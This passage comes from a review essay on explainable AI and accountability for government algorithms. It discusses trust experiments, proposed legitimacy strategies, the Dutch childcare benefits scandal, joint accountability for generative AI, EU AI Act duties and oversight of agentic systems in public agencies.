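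Explainability made the algorithm seem more trustworthy in both scenarios, but accessibility had a significant effect only in the welfare scenario. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, by Fang and colleagues (2025). They confirmed the effect of explainability in China but found that accessibility also mattered there.

The experiments dealt with visas and welfare fraud, the subjects of two of the three cases that de Bruijn and colleagues put in the worst cell of their grid, so explanations can raise trust even there. But the conditions were easier than in real politics, because no participant had lost a visa and no opposition party was attacking the explanation. People may also find an algorithm more trustworthy and still not accept its refusal.

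Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found a similar effect with a mock version of a tool that the Dutch police use to advise citizens. They tested several kinds of explanation in two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, and concluded that any kind strengthened trust. They suggest that people may just appreciate the effort to explain. That would help governments gain trust but would be worrying for accountability, because a poor explanation of a bad system might strengthen trust as much as a good one.

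More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. The Delft study *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), on predictive policing, treats both too little and too much trust as problems. Explanations can cause either. Open Government Partnership describes an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues (2020) in which 200 people classified film reviews with a machine-learning system's help. When the researchers highlighted the words behind a prediction or displayed the system's confidence, participants trusted the system less, mostly when it was right.

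The review also covers a survey experiment by Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2022), whose results fit the pessimists' view better. They gave 1,460 American adults scenarios about algorithms in child welfare and the courts. Participants judged the government more harshly when an algorithm was opaque, but most harshly when it was biased, and explaining an algorithm does not remove its bias. Conservatives were more forgiving than liberals, which supports the claim that political preferences affect how people respond.

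Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked about control as well as trust. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail. Some described people doing the work, some described AI doing it with clear benefits, and some added a paragraph about a risk. The risks were that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

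Compared with the human version, a description of AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. When the description included a risk, trust fell below its level in the human version, and the sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4.

The researchers did not test explanations, and people unsurprisingly react badly to a paragraph about risks. But the result for benefits alone is a problem for any government that measures success only by trust, since people can trust the government more while feeling less able to influence it.

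### Seven strategies

De Bruijn and colleagues propose seven ways for governments to make decisions more legitimate, alongside XAI or in place of it:

1. Justify the decision instead of explaining the algorithm.
2. Negotiate the design with the public and other interested parties.
3. Explain the design process, including who took part and how they settled disagreements.
4. Build institutions, such as regulators and review committees, that can oppose developers and users.
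5. Use competing algorithms and datasets.
6. Design algorithms around values such as equal treatment.
7. Let professionals challenge the output.

They recommend combining several of these, and acknowledge that they have not tested any.

The first strategy would require judges to justify their verdicts whether or not they follow the risk score. In the American case, according to the paper, a judge who departs from the score has to give reasons, while nobody has to justify the score itself. Under the proposal, "the computer gave a seven" would not be enough. The judge would have to explain properly what the algorithm does or set its output aside. This avoids many of the technical challenges. However, a judge could still follow the score and write independent-sounding reasons afterwards, and reasons for single verdicts would not reveal a pattern across thousands of them.

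In *Beyond Transparency*, the Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk addresses that second weakness. She starts with counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. An applicant might learn that she needs more money in the bank. This helps her, but it also gives the state power over her life, because she has to take the advice on authority. Pamuk imagines parents who learn from a child protection algorithm that they must move house to keep their child. Pamuk thinks publishing technical details is no better, since it mainly empowers the experts who can read them.

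Pamuk would have governments justify the whole system in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. For SyRI, this would have meant defending the choice to search only poor neighbourhoods and saying how many false suspicions were acceptable. The state could have done both without publishing any indicators, so its worry about people adjusting their behaviour would have been a poor excuse for not doing so. De Bruijn and colleagues mostly want decisions that society accepts, whereas Pamuk wants citizens to be able to contest a system and hold someone responsible for it. If a clear justification led the public to reject an unfair system, Pamuk would presumably count that as a success.

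Negotiating an algorithm's design would move some of this argument earlier, because the parties would discuss which variables it may use, which decisions it may make, and where people stay in control. The authors want the parties to reach a consensus, but also define wicked problems by the lack of one. A compromise that the losing side can accept seems more realistic.

To let professionals challenge the output, the paper suggests that caseworkers and the algorithm judge the same visa applications separately, and that someone investigate why they disagree when they do. This could bring out knowledge that isn't recorded in any database. But it can't expose a bias that the caseworkers and the algorithm share. Professionals also trust advice more when it matches what they already think, as Selten and colleagues found with police officers.

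### Two algorithms that agree

The fifth strategy has the same weakness. An agency would run two algorithms trained on independently collected data, accept a result when they agree, and give the case to a person when they don't. Suppose that each algorithm gets 100 out of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong (own calculation):

| Overlap between their errors | Cases where they agree | Wrong decisions among these | Cases for a person |
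|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 820 | 10 (1.2%) | 180 |
| Half of the errors shared | 900 | 50 (5.6%) | 100 |
| All errors shared | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |

The check works very well if the two algorithms make independent errors. If their errors are identical, the second algorithm adds nothing, but the two always agree, and an agency could easily mistake that agreement for a sign of quality. The paper also warns of such false trust.

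Independent data will be hard to find in government. Janssen's own framework for data governance has agencies reuse one authoritative registry, which is efficient but means that two algorithms would both read the housing applicant's income as €2,900. Fraud systems have a similar problem if they learn from the same past investigations. On a wicked problem, where people dispute what the right answer is, agreement between two algorithms does little to resolve the dispute.

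### Leaving out race and gender

The authors' sixth strategy is for designers to make an algorithm ignore data that could lead to discrimination, such as age, gender and race. Earlier in the paper, they explain why this can fail. The American system did not use race, but other variables reflected it, and the result was what they call "false objectivity".

In an invented example, a city has two districts with 100 benefit recipients each. In the north, 80 of them have a migrant background, and in the south 20 do. An algorithm that uses only the district selects everyone in the north for investigation. It has then selected 80% of the city's recipients with a migrant background and 20% of the others, without any data on origin.

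The paper also advises designers to test whether the unwanted variables affect the outcome, which is the more useful half of its advice. To do this, an agency must know the origin of the people it checks, so it has to collect or estimate the data that the algorithm should ignore. It also has to know which groups to compare. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, studied a model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for re-examination. It had 315 variables, which give 49,455 possible pairs, and describing a single mother took about five. Rotterdam had built tools to test for unequal effects, but the model's operators never used them.

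### Risks outside the algorithm

Buszydlik and colleagues, who also work at Delft, used the Rotterdam model to ask how much XAI could achieve at its very best. They mapped the people and procedures around the model and identified five ways in which things could go wrong:

- The data are poor or biased.
- Officials misread the results or cannot correct them.
- Recipients do not learn that a model selected them.
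- Complaints come late or not at all.
- The model selects the same innocent people again and again.

They concluded that XAI could reasonably mitigate only two of these hazards, the misreading of results and the trouble with complaints. Even for these two, one method for generating counterfactual explanations produced advice that changed up to 70 variables at once. The other three hazards need changes in administration, such as telling people why the city is investigating them. The researchers take this as support for the third and fourth strategies, explaining processes and building institutions. Their evidence is a desk study of one city, and they did not estimate how likely or serious each hazard was, so the study does not show how much of the harm XAI could prevent.

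Institutions also need enough power to act on what they find. De Bruijn and colleagues want review bodies to serve as countervailing powers, with the standing to oppose those who build or use a system. Janssen later proposed that all parties to a system also answer to each other for its results. Some of SyRI's critics had such standing. According to Wieringa, the Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, both objected before SyRI came into use, but parliament approved it without debate. By the time the court ruled in 2020, the municipalities had finished or cancelled all five projects.

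## Who should answer when a government algorithm causes harm?

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused parents and made them pay back their benefits. Nouws describes in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (2026) how this pushed many of them into debt and left them with hardly any way to put things right. Legislators make the rules behind a government algorithm, managers approve the software, developers build it and officials act on its output, so each can blame someone else. Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen add in *AI-augmented government transformation* (2025) that people who examine such cases often focus on improving the algorithm and overlook the organisation that uses it.

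### The digital cage

In *Dismantling Digital Cages*, Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe (2022) use the idea of a "digital cage" to explain such wrongful accusations. They took the term from Peeters and Widlak, who adapted the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage" of rules and procedures. In a digital cage, software and databases replace those rules. Officials can do only what the system allows, laws are applied as the programmers interpreted them, and an error in one system spreads to every system that depends on it.

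Peeters and Widlak described a woman with an incorrect car registration, which led to large, unjustified tax debts at several public organisations. Nobody told her about the error, and she could not find out who had made it or who could correct it. (Under the 2020 data governance framework, she could at least have turned to the steward of the registry.)

Nouws and colleagues studied how public bodies end up with such systems. They observed ten meetings of a group of Dutch municipalities, provinces and executive agencies that were developing ways to control their algorithms, and interviewed four of the project leaders. They found that the organisations concentrated on the technology and neglected the values a system was supposed to serve. Whether anyone considered how the software would affect people's work depended on the individuals involved. The organisations also treated design as a fixed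 sequence from order to delivery, with little room to go back and change things.

The focus on technology arose because IT departments end up in charge. The department that needs a system is supposed to set the system's goals, but it has to ask the IT department what is possible. An outside company often builds the system because most public organisations lack the capacity.

Ten meetings and four interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are, and the researchers did not trace any of the habits to a particular wrong decision. The organisations had joined a project to improve their control over algorithms, so other organisations may well do worse.

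### Designing the whole system

Nouws's 2026 dissertation, which Janssen supervised, compares the childcare scandal with three other cases, including Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the search for debts among welfare recipients. Nouws argues that the harm came from arbitrary power. A system exercises such power if its decisions rest only on the will of those who control it, if the people affected cannot contest them, if nobody can predict or understand them, or if they are unfair in individual cases.

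Designers can cause harm by settling political questions on their own, or by failing to match the software to the procedures around it. For example, a hypothetical agency might install software that refuses applications within seconds but add no staff to its objections office.

Nouws proposes a team that is responsible for the whole design, including the software, the rules and the people who work with them. The team maps these parts and how they interact. Elected politicians set the goals and limits beforehand and comment on the result.

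A few politicians and public servants in one Dutch municipality tried this out on an imaginary system for paying an allowance. The map helped the specialists understand one another. For instance, a policy officer seemed to assume that staff would check all applications by hand, and two colleagues who were more technical explained why that was not feasible.

The group was worse at finding fault with its own work. The public servants went through the list of forms of arbitrary power and decided that none applied to their designs. They trusted the objection procedure to catch mistakes but hardly specified how it would work, even though people in the real cases had been unable to get mistakes corrected. They also worried that politicians would interfere with their expertise, and neither side revised its own work after hearing from the other. Nouws calls the test exploratory. Only two politicians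 and two public servants took part to the end, and the results had no real consequences for anyone.

### Many parts and no controller

Nouws wants a team to take charge of the design, but Janssen (2025), in *Responsible governance of generative AI*, doubts that anyone can be in charge of everything that happens afterwards. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code. Governments can use it to draft policy documents, legislation and recommendations.

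Janssen views an organisation that uses generative AI as a complex adaptive system, whose many parts keep reacting to one another, so nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole by studying the parts separately. In a government agency, the parts include staff, software, data, suppliers and the public. He concludes that managers can guide such a system but cannot fully control it.

Language models undermine what Janssen calls predictive accountability. A car manufacturer can test a car under known conditions, guarantee it is safe, and answer for it if it is not. The supplier of a language model cannot foresee everything an agency's staff will ask it, and the agency usually cannot inspect the model. Managers who do not understand the system may also avoid responsibility for it, because a failure could damage their careers.

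Janssen proposes joint accountability instead of dividing responsibility into small portions beforehand. The departments and companies involved accept that they answer to each other for making the system work as intended, and they share the consequences. They analyse risks together and exchange what they learn. He expects this will sometimes lead them to decide against using a system.

Janssen sets out seven principles for putting this into practice. Suppose a benefits agency uses a vendor's language model to summarise applications and propose decisions. In March the vendor installs a new version, which sometimes mistakes a one-off payment for monthly income. A man who has just received €1,800 in back pay applies for a benefit. The system proposes a refusal, and a caseworker signs it.

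| Principle | What it could require in this case |
|---|---|
| Start from public values | Before buying the system, the agency asks claimants what they expect of it and decides how many wrong refusals would be too many |
| Data provenance | The agency keeps the original payslip, labels the summary as machine-written and records the model version |
| Mechanisms for dealing with society | The agency tells the man how to complain and looks for patterns in complaints |
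| Countervailing mechanisms | An employee with no stake in the project speaks for claimants and can oppose the use of the system |
| Joint accountability | The agency and the vendor agree who tests updates, who repairs errors and how they share the cost of compensation |
| Multiple lines of defence | The vendor tests the new version, the agency tries it on old cases, the caseworker checks the payslip and an auditor samples refusals |
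| Enabling learning | The agency reopens similar refusals since March, and the vendor adds back pay to its tests |

Janssen gives each principle only a few sentences, so an agency would have to work out such details itself. Provenance would probably help this man most, because without the payslip and the version number nobody could show that the update caused the error. Provenance also protects later decisions, because if the summary goes into his file without a label, next year's system may treat it as a fact. Janssen warns of the same problem with policy documents, where organisations will have to work out which were written by people and which by a machine.

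### Who can demand an answer?

Joint accountability governs the relationship between the agency and the vendor, but it does not by itself require anyone to answer to the man.

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) uses a stricter definition of accountability, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

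The agency could hold its vendor to account if the contract allowed it to demand test results and withhold payment. But the vendor might claim trade secrecy, and the agency might lack the expertise to judge the answers or depend too heavily on the system to threaten to stop using it. The vendor would be even less able to hold the agency to account, because the agency is its customer. Both would also prefer to keep the error out of the newspapers, so if they answered only to each other, they could agree not to disclose it.

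Janssen proposes countervailing powers to address this risk. An organisation could make a different person responsible for each public value, and auditors should be able to examine the algorithms. These people could ask questions and pass judgement, but they may not be able to impose consequences. An employee who speaks for claimants still works for the agency, and Janssen does not explain what happens if management overrules her. The independent review bodies that he and his co-authors proposed in 2022 would be in a stronger position to impose consequences.

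A forum also needs information. Busuioc describes a case in which a Wisconsin judge referred to a defendant's COMPAS risk score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Neither the judge nor the defendant knew how the program had calculated the score, because its developer kept the method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still found no violation of his right to due process. The court had all the authority a forum needs, but the defendant could not challenge the basis of his score. Busuioc concludes that governments should not use secret or uninterpretable models for decisions with such serious effects on individuals.

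Busuioc and Janssen also differ on whether a lack of control excuses anyone from accountability. Janssen, citing the philosopher Andreas Matthias, writes that developers and users of machines that learn autonomously cannot be held accountable for the machines' behaviour, because they have too little control over it. Busuioc argues that administrators cannot outsource their duty to give reasons. In her view, managers are responsible for buying systems that let staff fulfil this duty, and officials are responsible for the decisions they make. She expects developers to test for fairness and transparency as well as technical performance.

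Her position is more convincing on the back pay. The agency could not have predicted this particular error, but it could have predicted that some would occur, and it chose to use the system anyway. It should therefore answer to the man for the refusal and compensate him. The agency and the vendor could then divide the bill under their joint arrangement.

Holding individual officials responsible is harder to defend given Green's argument that people mostly cannot check algorithms. A 2026 commentary, Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI*, similarly argues that a human reviewer preserved accountability when software only flagged risks or ranked options and an official visibly made the decision, but that this becomes less true as systems coordinate decisions across an organisation. The caseworker should probably answer for not checking the payslip, but not for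 a workload that left no time to do so.

### Do generative systems learn from their users?

The case for joint accountability rests partly on Janssen's claim that a generative system learns once people use it, so its behaviour keeps changing. Janssen states this without much qualification, but it is only indirectly true of most language models. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, though the vendor may save conversations to train a later version, and the product may keep notes or search the agency's files. If a caseworker corrects the model on Monday, it will usually not have learned from the correction by Tuesday.

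As evidence of change, Janssen cites the computer scientists Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of ChatGPT from March and June 2023 and found that its answers had become worse in some areas. Their results show that a vendor's service can change considerably between versions, but not that the model was learning from conversations as they happened.

This distinction makes it easier to hold someone to account, because a person at the vendor decides to release each update. The agency can demand notice of updates, test each new version on a few hundred old applications before switching, and store the version number with every decision. If wrong refusals begin with the March version, the agency knows to examine that update.

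The agency still fits the idea of a complex adaptive system, even if the model fits it less well. Caseworkers may check less carefully once they trust the summaries, and applicants may learn which phrases work, but a vendor's release notes don't cover these changes.

### Rules before use and rules that evolve

Janssen recommends testing governance in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm, to get it right before using AI. He also writes that governance should evolve with the system. These recommendations are in tension, because if nobody can predict how the system will develop, no trial can show that the governance will be good enough.

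An agency could resolve much of this by deciding which rules to settle before launch and which to revise later. It can settle early who may switch the system off, where people can appeal and who pays compensation, because none of these depends on which error occurs. It can adjust how many cases it samples, or which errors it looks for, as it gains experience. If everything is open to revision, the parties can rewrite their duties after something has gone wrong. A simple safeguard would be to judge each decision by the rules that applied at the time.

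Legislation can impose some duties. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, regulates organisations, although Janssen complains that it deals only with technology. He mentions its provisions on sandboxes and on disclosing AI-generated content. Constantino, in *Accountable AI*, emphasises that accountability depends on the obligations of both the developers and the "deployers" of AI systems, and that the Act requires human oversight.

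The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. An organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system works and keep its logs. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties cover staff and procedures, so the complaint goes too far. Janssen is more convincing when he writes that regulation does not specify which internal arrangements would meet its requirements. An agency that uses a language model only to draft policy documents would also probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

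Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like the one in the benefits example. The Act therefore contains duties that agencies do not necessarily have to meet yet.

### Who has time for all this?

Tangi and colleagues interviewed 14 people involved in government AI projects in ten European countries, most of them IT managers. The interviewees said a lot of work continues after launch, such as labelling data, retraining models and checking results.

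A manager in Portugal had a team of 30 people for 14 AI applications, and the team spent 65% of its time maintaining and improving them. If everyone worked full-time, that comes to about 1.4 people per application (own calculation). The figure includes improvements, so it does not measure the staff time needed for upkeep alone. The same manager said the team had to train a chatbot every day for 18 to 24 months before it worked well enough.

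A Finnish director described annual reviews that compare the AI's output with the previous year's and assess legal and ethical risks. These reviews are a useful safeguard, but if the agency in the example relied on them alone, it might take many months to discover the March error.

The researchers deliberately chose complex projects, which probably need more work than a standard tool. They interviewed the people who run the projects, not the citizens affected by them, and did not measure whether the extra work led to better decisions. Still, the interviews suggest that a small municipality would struggle to carry out all seven principles and would have to rely on its vendor for some of the checks on that vendor.

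*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software. It draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies. In these agencies, separate units oversaw data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and some could veto a project. The units usually got involved at set moments, such as when there was a new project or a new kind of data. An agent that works continuously across departments does not fit this routine well.

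These units resemble the countervailing powers that Janssen recommends, but the officials interviewed described the relationship with them as adversarial, and some project teams reduced their plans before the units saw them. This may have prevented some bad ideas, but it also meant that nobody discussed them. Officials who had worked in mixed teams that included the overseers reported more success. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want to give operational departments a larger role in oversight and keep some of it central.

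Mixed teams come close to joint accountability, but overseers who help build a system may find it harder to reject later. An agency could put some overseers in the team and give others the veto. Six officials, all recruited through a course on AI in government, are too few to show whether this would work. They also judged success as insiders, and a project that goes smoothly for its team can still go badly for claimants.

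In *Improvising Accountability*, Gagua (2025) studied what staff do when nobody has divided the responsibilities. She spent a year and a half at a Dutch regulator that was developing AI to select targets for inspection, and interviewed 15 people. One manager recalled that the team had expected the legal department to document the risks, while "they assumed we had it". Staff ended up with what she calls "responsibility without mandate", and improvised procedures. For example, data scientists built a tool to explain the model's output, then realised that most users did not understand it.

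Gagua sees this improvisation as a sign of resilience and thinks staff have to invent procedures because the institutions they need do not exist yet. Nouws disagrees with this kind of explanation and argues that the democratic and legal institutions already exist but officials fail to uphold them when they design algorithms, which Nouws calls "institutional neglect". Both may be partly right. A regulator may lack a procedure for choosing an explanation tool, but it already has managers who could decide which department documents the risks.

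Her findings are preliminary and come from one organisation. Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, reviewed 21 studies and found that similar measures succeeded in some settings and failed in others, depending partly on how well they fitted the organisation and on who had power and expertise. Improvised arrangements may therefore suit a particular office better than standard rules, but they can leave an outsider with no record of who made a decision. If a company later challenges an inspection in court, the regulator has to be able to say who approved the model and why.
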